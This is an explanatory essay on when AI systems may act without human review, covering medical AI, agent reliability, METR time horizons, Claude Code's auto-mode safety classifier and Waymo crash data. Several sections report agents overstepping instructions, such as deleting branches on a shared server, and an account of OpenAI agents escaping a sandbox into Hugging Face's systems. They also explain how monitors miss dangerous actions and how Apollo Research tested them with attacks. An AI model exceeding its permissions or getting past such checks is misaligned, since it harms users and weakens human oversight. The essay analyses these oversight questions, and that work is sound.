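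About 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so about 600 of every 10,000 patients whom DERM assesses would have it. DERM would miss 30 of those cancers on its own, or 12 with a second reader. If DERM discharged 3,000 of the patients and the company charged its usual £17 for each second read, finding the extra 18 cancers would cost £51,000, or about £2,800 each. Hospital dermatologists would also have to see the patients whose discharges the second readers stopped, possibly over a thousand people.

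The benefit could be much smaller with a better version of DERM, since the second readers of version B caught no cancers. But NICE didn't require DERM to perform as well alone as it did with a reviewer before hospitals could use it alone. The committee relied on evidence that DERM would miss no more cancers than a dermatologist. Requiring it to be clearly better than dermatologists would have been much stricter. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a meta-analysis, found that AI alone performed about as well as conventional examination with a magnifying lens, but not consistently better.

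NICE and Utah also asked for some cases to be excluded, for human review at the start and for data collection afterwards. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway aren't eligible for DERM. These precautions reduce the number of people exposed to errors and may reveal a faulty system sooner, but they don't require the system to make fewer errors on the cases it decides.

Utah could use its first phase to set such a requirement. Doctors are now stopping some renewals, and independent reviewers could work out how many of those would have seriously harmed a patient. That number, minus any harm the doctors cause by wrongly delaying treatment, is roughly how much more harm the same system would do without their review. The state could then decide whether to accept that extra harm or require Doctronic to reduce the system's errors first.

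## Software agents that act faster than people can review

A doctor who reviews a prescription renewal in Utah has one decision to approve or stop, while a software agent turns one request into a chain of actions. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might read forty files, edit six, install a package, run tests and send the result to a shared server. Other agents send messages or make payments.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. A person who approves every step gives up much of that speed. The amount of work to check is also growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That was 62% more than in September,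 and the researchers presumably didn't have 62% more time to check the work.

### How errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
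|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The more steps a job has, the more accurate each step needs to be. If a company can tolerate one failed job in ten, its agent can make about one error per 100 steps when jobs have ten steps, but only about one per 1,000 when jobs have a hundred.

These figures are too pessimistic if the agent can find and repair its own mistakes. A coding agent often can, because a mistake may make the program crash or fail a test. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The share of errors repaired this way has the same effect as a reviewer's catch rate. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks that agents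 can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Saved versions help too. Suppose a test after every ten steps reveals any error, and the agent can go back to the last good version and try again. Each block of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time, so a 100-step job takes about 111 steps on average. If the only test came at the end and the agent had to start over after each failure, the job would take about 273 steps.

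The formula is also too pessimistic when errors cluster in certain jobs. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine jobs out of ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average reliability is 99% per step, but it completes 90% of its 100-step jobs without an error. METR found similar clustering with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks in that last group.

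None of this helps with irreversible mistakes. If an agent errs on average once in 100 steps, and one error in ten permanently destroys something, then nearly one in ten 100-step jobs will include permanent damage, even if the agent repairs every other error.

### What it costs to demand more reliability

METR's measurements show how much shorter an agent's tasks must be if it has to succeed more often. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. Both measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work alone.

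Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports both figures for version 1.1 of METR's tasks, from METR data accessed in October 2026. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the tasks the model can complete by a factor of about ten.

Most organisations would want an unreviewed agent to fail less than one time in five. METR's curve has the form

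*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that *k* is about 0.6, which makes it possible to extend the curve to higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | about 18 minutes |
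| 99% | about 20 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. The 18-minute estimate falls within that range, so the true figure could be quite different.

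The published horizons are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 61 hours at 50% success and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80% success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurements "extremely noisy". METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks because the best models can already do most of them. GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had horizons of 5.9 hours and 66 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled between the two models while the 80% horizon barely changed, but the intervals are so wide that this difference may be due to chance. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success shows nothing about reliable performance.

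METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when scored on the quality of the whole result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own statement that very few of the tasks are "punishing", meaning that an agent can usually make a mistake and carry on. The tasks are therefore a poor guide to work in which one wrong payment or deletion matters more than everything else the agent does.

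In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse at those that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Figures from real work are lower too. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolating METR's results greatly overestimates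 the length of real research tasks that AI can do alone. OpenAI's agents and tasks differ from METR's, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the messiness of real work. An organisation would do better to test an agent on the organisation's own tasks than to rely on either set of figures.

### Asking the user every time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

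A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will accept 99% of them. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

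Only 143 testers rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. This is lower than any catch rate in the medical experiments, including the inexperienced radiologists' 20%. Testers caught the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. People might be more careful with their own projects than with a stranger's. But the command was clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to spot.

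Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, expects the same decline. He told *The Register* that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and customers will run more of them if nobody has to approve each action. Anthropic has a similar interest and designed its own experiment, but the fall from 17% to 5% fits what Brandwine describes.

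As an alternative, Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, narrow permissions and a complete log, and the person who set it to work remains responsible for what it does. That responsibility gives people a reason to be careful about what they delegate. But a log can't stop a harmful action, and knowing who is responsible doesn't restore a deleted database, so the narrow permissions and automatic safeguards in his proposal have to prevent the damage.

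People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of the rejected plans may reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake by the agent, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one meaningful decision than to dozens of small ones.

### Replacing the user with an automatic check

In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. A fast filter, which errs on the side of blocking, first screens each action. If it flags one, a slower stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision.

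Before the launch, Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through more actions that should have been blocked. One reason to accept this is that a session goes back to asking the user after twenty blocks. False alarms would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. A single false alarm does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

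The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic acknowledges that a miss rate of 17% would arguably be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, but its later experiment suggests that few people check that carefully. The automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to testers.

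Keeping the testers as a second check would have added very little. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of those missed commands, compared with 13.6% overall, which suggests that the commands the automatic check missed were also harder for people to spot. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an automatic check should therefore measure the reviewer's catch rate on the errors the check misses, rather than on all errors.

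Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. An AI model judged which actions were harmful.

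Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the automatic check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* recommends saving human approval for actions that nobody can undo, and Chow's rule for referring cases shows why this makes sense. Suppose a careful check takes one minute and reversing a bad edit takes ten. Because the check takes a tenth as long as fixing the mistake, the agent should go ahead without asking whenever it is at least 90% likely to be right. If a wrong deletion would take 500 hours of work to replace, the agent should ask first unless it is at least 99.997% likely to be right.

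Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in roughly this way:

- The agent can read and search files freely, because this changes nothing.
- It can also edit files inside the project freely. Programmers keep projects under version control, which means that software stores earlier versions, so they can inspect an edit and reverse it.
- Most other actions go through the automatic check, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

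Some of the strictest rules cover permanent harm. By default, the check blocks actions such as overwriting a project's shared history or deleting cloud storage in bulk. The designers intended it never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside service, because the disclosure can't be undone. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work within a coding project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and deleted them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Listing and matching the branches did no harm, and the agent could have redone either step after a mistake. Only the deletion needed approval, and an approval request naming the branches and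 the server would have given the user a good chance of noticing any misunderstanding.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. One common command discards all the changes a programmer has made since last saving a version. This could destroy a day's work, but it is harmless if there are no such changes. Auto mode checks whether a project has unsaved changes before it decides on such a command. An agent can also be wrong about what it is acting on, for example by treating a shared database as a private test copy.

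Reversibility is one of five criteria Ghanem lists for deciding how much autonomy an action should have. The others are how serious the consequences are, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify the result, and how exposed it is to attackers. A reversible action can still do harm if nobody notices the mistake in time. An agent that changes the prices in an online shop can change them back, but by then customers may have placed thousands of orders at the wrong price.

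Designers can often make an action reversible instead of asking someone to approve it. If deleted files stay in a recycling folder for a month, a mistaken deletion wastes only ten minutes instead of 500 hours, and the required confidence falls from 99.997% to 90%. The American military standard ranks this kind of design change above procedures, and it works even when the user isn't paying attention.

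Another option is to run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can't affect anything outside. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious to maintain, because every new tool needs its own setup and any task that needs internet access breaks the isolation. Isolation can also fail. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Designers can treat everything inside a sandbox as reversible only if they are sure the agent can't get out.

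Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment gives little reason to trust the review of a user who has already approved fifty requests that day. The advice makes more sense if users have to approve only these high-stakes changes, and if their organisation tests whether they catch dangerous changes.

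## Whether a higher bar prevents more harm than it causes

A high accuracy requirement can keep out systems that would make fewer mistakes than the people who do the work now. Some ethicists and engineers therefore argue for *human parity*, meaning that a system may work without review once it makes mistakes no more often than the people it replaces.

### Scans that nobody reads

*When can we Kick (Some) Humans "Out of the Loop"?* (Muyskens, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about lumbar spinal stenosis, a painful narrowing in the lower spine. It discusses Spine AI, which a team at Singapore's National University Hospital built to measure the narrowing on MRI scans. In a trial, Spine AI graded scans about as well as radiologists who specialise in the condition. One of the paper's five authors helped develop the system.

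Muyskens and colleagues would let such a system read scans without a radiologist if it met three criteria:

- It makes no more errors than human experts.
- An error carries little risk for the patient.
- Faster, cheaper or more accurate readings would greatly improve people's wellbeing.

They think Spine AI meets the second criterion because the condition isn't life-threatening and a clinician sees the patient both before and after the scan. A false positive is unlikely to cause needless surgery, since a surgeon examines the patient and the scan before operating. They say less about false negatives, though a patient whose scan is wrongly read as normal may never reach the surgeon.

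Because the surgeon can still stop an operation, this is an argument for removing one reviewer and keeping another. Muyskens and colleagues accept this, and describe their proposal as removing some humans from one loop. Removing the radiologist could still let considerably more errors affect treatment. If a radiologist would catch 60% of the machine's errors and the surgeon half of the rest, 20% of the errors would affect treatment, compared with 50% without the radiologist.

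The savings they cite also come from using Spine AI with a radiologist. This combination cut the time for a report from about ten minutes to three, which would save Singapore about 7,800 hours a year on 67,000 scans. Removing the radiologist would save the remaining three minutes per scan, or about 3,350 hours a year. Singapore could therefore get 70% of the total time savings with the radiologist still involved.

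The argument is much stronger for poor countries. Patients there can wait months for a diagnosis, and some hospitals have such a backlog that nobody ever reads the scans. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people, 300 of whom have stenosis, and its only radiologist has time to read 400 of the scans. If she finds 95% of the cases in those scans, she diagnoses 114 people. A machine that finds only 85% would diagnose another 153 people if it read the remaining 600 scans. A rule that the machine must first match her 95% would leave those 153 people undiagnosed.

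In this example, even requiring human parity is too strict, so the point about unread scans undermines the first of the three criteria and may undermine the second. Muyskens and colleagues mention a trial in Hong Kong in which a system looked for bleeding inside the skull with no human in the loop, although a missed bleed can kill. But a bad reading can be worse than none if a false all-clear stops a patient from seeking help. A health ministry with a cheap machine may also feel less pressure to train radiologists.

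### Releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

Nobody inside a driverless taxi can take over in time to prevent a crash, so the standard ISO 26262 would give the car no credit for a driver's help. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled American road deaths to find out whether a very strict requirement for driverless cars would save lives. The inputs to their model, described in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), include how quickly the cars improve, how quickly people adopt them, how much people drive, and how safe ordinary cars become. The table shows two of the 500 scenarios they examined.

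| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The initial 10% advantage contributes little to this result. In a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer would save about 185 lives a year if they drove 5% of all miles. Cars that are 90% safer would save about 26,600 if they drove 80% of all miles. Early release saves more lives because the country reaches that later stage sooner.

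The model assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early-release scenario, they become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late-release cars go on sale. If a company could learn as much from simulations and supervised test drives, delaying release would cause fewer additional deaths. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra defends learning on the road by comparing the cars to new human drivers, who get a licence at "a fairly low threshold of performance" because they need practice.

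Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. But the numbers don't account for how the public might react to deaths. Groves told Transport Topics that early deaths could put the whole technology "on ice for 20 years". Kalra thinks the best policy probably lies between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones.

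Suppose a backlash would prevent early release from saving any of the 1.1 million lives, and late release carries no such risk. Under the two scenarios, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded about 47%. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

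A requirement to be 10% safer than people would also be nearly impossible to check before release by counting deaths. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier RAND research that found that driving enough test miles would take decades or longer. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than that rate. Proving a 10% improvement would take more than 20 billion miles.

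### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates about 4,000 driverless taxis in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The company publishes its own comparison with human drivers. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

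| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 |
| Compared with | Average drivers in five areas, adjusted for where the taxis drive | Human drivers in four cities |
| Crashes causing any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |
| Crashes a person would normally report to the police | – | 68% fewer |

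The 95% reduction means Waymo's taxis were in three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while average drivers would have been in about 58. For crashes that caused any injury, the figures are about 183 and 1,024. Waymo raised its estimate for human drivers to 1,024 because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment to the figure for serious injuries.

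IIHS had to make a different adjustment, because driverless car companies must report even tiny bumps. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* says IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and judged that people would have reported only 22% of them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that this left 64 crashes in which a Waymo car was driving itself, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may partly explain the differences between cities.

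Both analyses show that Waymo's taxis are much safer than average drivers on the roads they use, but neither shows that driverless cars in general are. IIHS could calculate a reliable crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company disclosed its mileage and federal rules generally don't require companies to. A regulator that required parity with human drivers couldn't currently use public data to check whether the other companies met that standard. According to Infobae, IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

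The evidence is also too thin to compare deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough to show an improvement. The federal reports for the year to May 2026 include one death, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi, fell into the road, and was hit by another car. According to Quartz (2026), the taxis drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison also excludes motorways, and snow is rare in its cities.

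### Average drivers and careful ones

The average driver is an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A Streetsblog USA headline calls the human bar "way too low". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher one by requiring the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

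Suppose careful drivers have 60% fewer crashes per mile than average drivers. A car that crashes 10% less often than average drivers would still crash more than twice as often as careful drivers, so it would fail the British test even though it would save lives by replacing average drivers. A car that crashes 82% less often than average drivers would pass, because it would crash less than half as often as careful drivers.

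We don't know how often careful drivers crash. Waymo tests its software against a simulated driver who is sober and watching the hazard, but it can't calculate a crash rate for real drivers like this because nobody records how many miles they drive. It also has no public data on professional taxi drivers, whom its cars may be replacing. Regulators may therefore have to rely partly on simulations to assess whether a car meets the British standard.

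Judging by Waymo's figures, automatic emergency braking seems to explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Some critics cited by Infobae think the comparison mainly shows how well such braking works, because the human figures also include old cars. But the braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent only about 12% of the total. In an analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

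### Who bears the harm and how long it lasts

A system can reduce total harm and still make some people less safe. If a careful driver with half the average risk switched to a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, her risk would rise by 80%. The same car would make a drunk driver and the pedestrians near him much safer. Regulators who look only at total harm would miss the careful driver's added risk.

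In Waymo's published results, its taxis were in 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than average drivers would have been, 86% fewer that injured a cyclist and 82% fewer that injured a motorcyclist. The smallest reduction was 48%, for injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These results don't suggest that Waymo's passengers benefit at other people's expense.

Cars that run the same software share its faults, but the company can stop them all at once, just as Michigan's agency stopped its automatic fraud findings. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled roadworks. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to motorway roadworks in Phoenix.

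Suppose an update makes Waymo's injury crashes ten times as frequent. If the company withdrew it after a week, its taxis would still have about 79% fewer injury crashes over the year than average drivers. If the fault lasted six months, almost the whole advantage would disappear. A regulator that accepts parity with human drivers should therefore also require the company to detect faults quickly.

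Annual averages can hide such problems. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says combined safety figures can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

### Whether people should tolerate fewer errors from AI

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that scientists don't generally agree on what error rates are acceptable, and surveys suggest that the public applies different limits to people and machines. A hospital in Copenhagen faced this question when it began using AI to diagnose arthritis from knee X-rays and the system misdiagnosed its first patient. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues surveyed the hospital's radiology staff, who on average would accept errors in 11.3% of these diagnoses from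 people but only 6.8% from AI.

Human readers and this AI system would both probably miss the stricter limit. In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts about 10–14% of the time. The AI system was wrong 13% of the time, so it would narrowly miss even the limit for people.

The survey was an informal phone poll at a morning meeting, and the participants included secretaries and administrators. It always asked about people first, which may have influenced the answers about AI. Lenskjold and colleagues analysed 44 answers after excluding one person who would accept an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would reduce the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

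The department was also using the system without immediate supervision, although trained staff read every X-ray later. Participants may therefore have wanted fewer errors from AI because nobody would correct them straight away, rather than because a machine made them. The survey can't separate these two reasons.

*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence* asked people with macular disease, which damages central vision, to rank different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether anyone checked the result. They cared much less about whether a human or an AI system made the decision, or whether the checker was human. In their written comments, however, many preferred a human to make the final decision with help from AI.

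Preferring human errors to machine errors can lead to more harm. Suppose human readers get 12% of 1,000 knee X-rays wrong and an AI system gets 10% wrong. A 6.8% limit that applies only to AI would exclude the system and leave 20 more patients with a wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis hurts a patient just as much when a person makes it. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association makes a similar complaint in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the record of human drivers.

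Still, people can have good reasons to be stricter with machines. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that most approved medical AI can't learn from its mistakes after release, so it will repeat a wrong answer if given the same X-ray again. A mistake that no person would make may also show that the tests missed a whole class of errors. Both concerns justify demanding more evidence or a safety margin, and both should weaken as the hospital gathers more data. A dislike of machines wouldn't weaken with more data, and it doesn't justify accepting more wrong diagnoses.

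A single failure is usually weak evidence. A system with a 13% error rate will get its first patient wrong about one time in eight, so the mistake in Copenhagen gave the staff little reason to doubt the earlier test. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people if it maintains reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

Regulators may have to consider even an unjustified preference, because a public backlash could delay a technology that saves lives. This could justify a threshold somewhat above parity, although independent evidence may also help prevent a backlash. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes the IIHS results as a key milestone for earning public trust.

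### The real alternative, the cost of delay and reversibility

Human parity compares a machine working alone with a person working alone, but an organisation can often use the machine with a reviewer instead. Suppose caseworkers get 10% of benefit claims wrong and a system gets 8% wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the system's errors and wrongly change 0.5% of its correct decisions, the final error rate is about 3.7%. An agency that removed the reviewers because the system had reached parity would more than double the number of errors. The increase would be much smaller if the reviewers caught few errors.

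The hospital with the unread scans has nobody to review an AI's readings. Putting a trained driver in every driverless taxi would cost much of what automation saves, and that driver might not react in time. In those cases, the fair comparison is between the AI working alone and what would happen without it, which is unread scans and human drivers.

The harm from delay depends on what happens to people while they wait. Once a car is clearly safer than the drivers it would replace, every year of delay leads to deaths that the car would have prevented. When HMRC suspended Child Benefit without first checking payroll records, waiting for that check would have meant that the government kept paying some ineligible families, and it could have tried to recover the money. A stricter requirement would therefore have cost HMRC little, while a similar one for cars could lead to many deaths.

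Irreversible harm is a reason for caution only if waiting is less harmful. A fatal crash is irreversible whether a person or a computer is driving, so the possibility of deaths can't by itself justify keeping a safer self-driving car off the road. In contrast, wrongly suspending someone's benefits can do lasting harm that a few more weeks of payments would not.

Organisations can also make it easier to reverse the decision to automate. They can start with few cases, keep the old process running, and withdraw review in stages, as Utah plans to do with prescriptions. This reduces the harm if automating turns out to be a mistake, so they can start before they are certain that the system is good enough. But they need to keep staff who can take over again, because a hospital that has dismissed its radiologists can't return to human readings as soon as it discovers a fault.

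## Decisions said to need a human whatever the accuracy

Some philosophers, lawyers and humanitarian organisations think no level of accuracy is enough for a system to make certain decisions alone. People who accept human parity as the threshold believe a system can become accurate enough. Suppose judges wrongly refuse parole in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and a program would wrongly refuse it in 50. Under human parity, the program should take over. Someone who thinks prisoners are entitled to a human decision would keep the judges, even though 50 more people would wrongly stay in prison.

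People who hold this view usually argue that someone must be answerable for the decision, that the person affected must be able to challenge it, or that it is degrading to be judged or killed by a machine. These arguments support different rules. For example, if an official takes responsibility for a benefits system, someone is answerable for its decisions, but that doesn't give claimants anyone to talk to.

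### Someone to answer for the decision

We usually hold people responsible only for what they could control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias gives the example of a candle. If it burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after its sale may do things that neither the owner nor the manufacturer could foresee. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*, because nobody had enough control over the machine to deserve the blame.

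Even when a system stops learning before its release, as most medical AI does, its developers can't predict every answer, but they can estimate how often it will be wrong. A hospital that lets a system clear 10,000 X-rays with a miss rate of 0.25% should expect about 25 misses. The hospital doesn't know which patients will be affected, but it chose to use the system knowing that some would be.

One way to close the gap is to have an expert approve each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this for a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, because the system is meant for places with no experienced pathologist. A clinic that had one to check every result wouldn't need the system.

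*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) raises the same problem in war. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. He argues that we can't fairly blame the programmers or the commanding officer for the machine's own choice, and that holding the machine responsible makes no sense. But he holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their families never learn who decided to kill them or why. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. His argument doesn't cover missiles that only find their own way to a target, which he thinks raise no new ethical questions.

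Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to drop this requirement, because the military advantages that lead them to build autonomous weapons are also reasons to let the weapons decide when to fire. Waiting for a person becomes a disadvantage as battles speed up.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that Sparrow's position is incoherent because it assumes a machine that makes real decisions but can't be responsible for them. If the machine doesn't really decide anything, the people behind it are responsible, and if it does, we should be able to hold it responsible as we would any other agent.

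In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. They call this a "blank check". A general could sign one for a weapon, and a hospital's medical director could sign one for every X-ray an AI system clears. The families of people killed by the weapon would then know whom to blame, although the general might not be able to tell them why the machine chose its target. If the general faced real punishment, the blank check would also give him a strong reason to insist on thorough testing.

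Neither the general nor the medical director would have to review individual decisions. So the need for someone answerable is a good reason to name a responsible person before a system starts work, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each output.

### Blame without control

Adding a reviewer can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company that built it.

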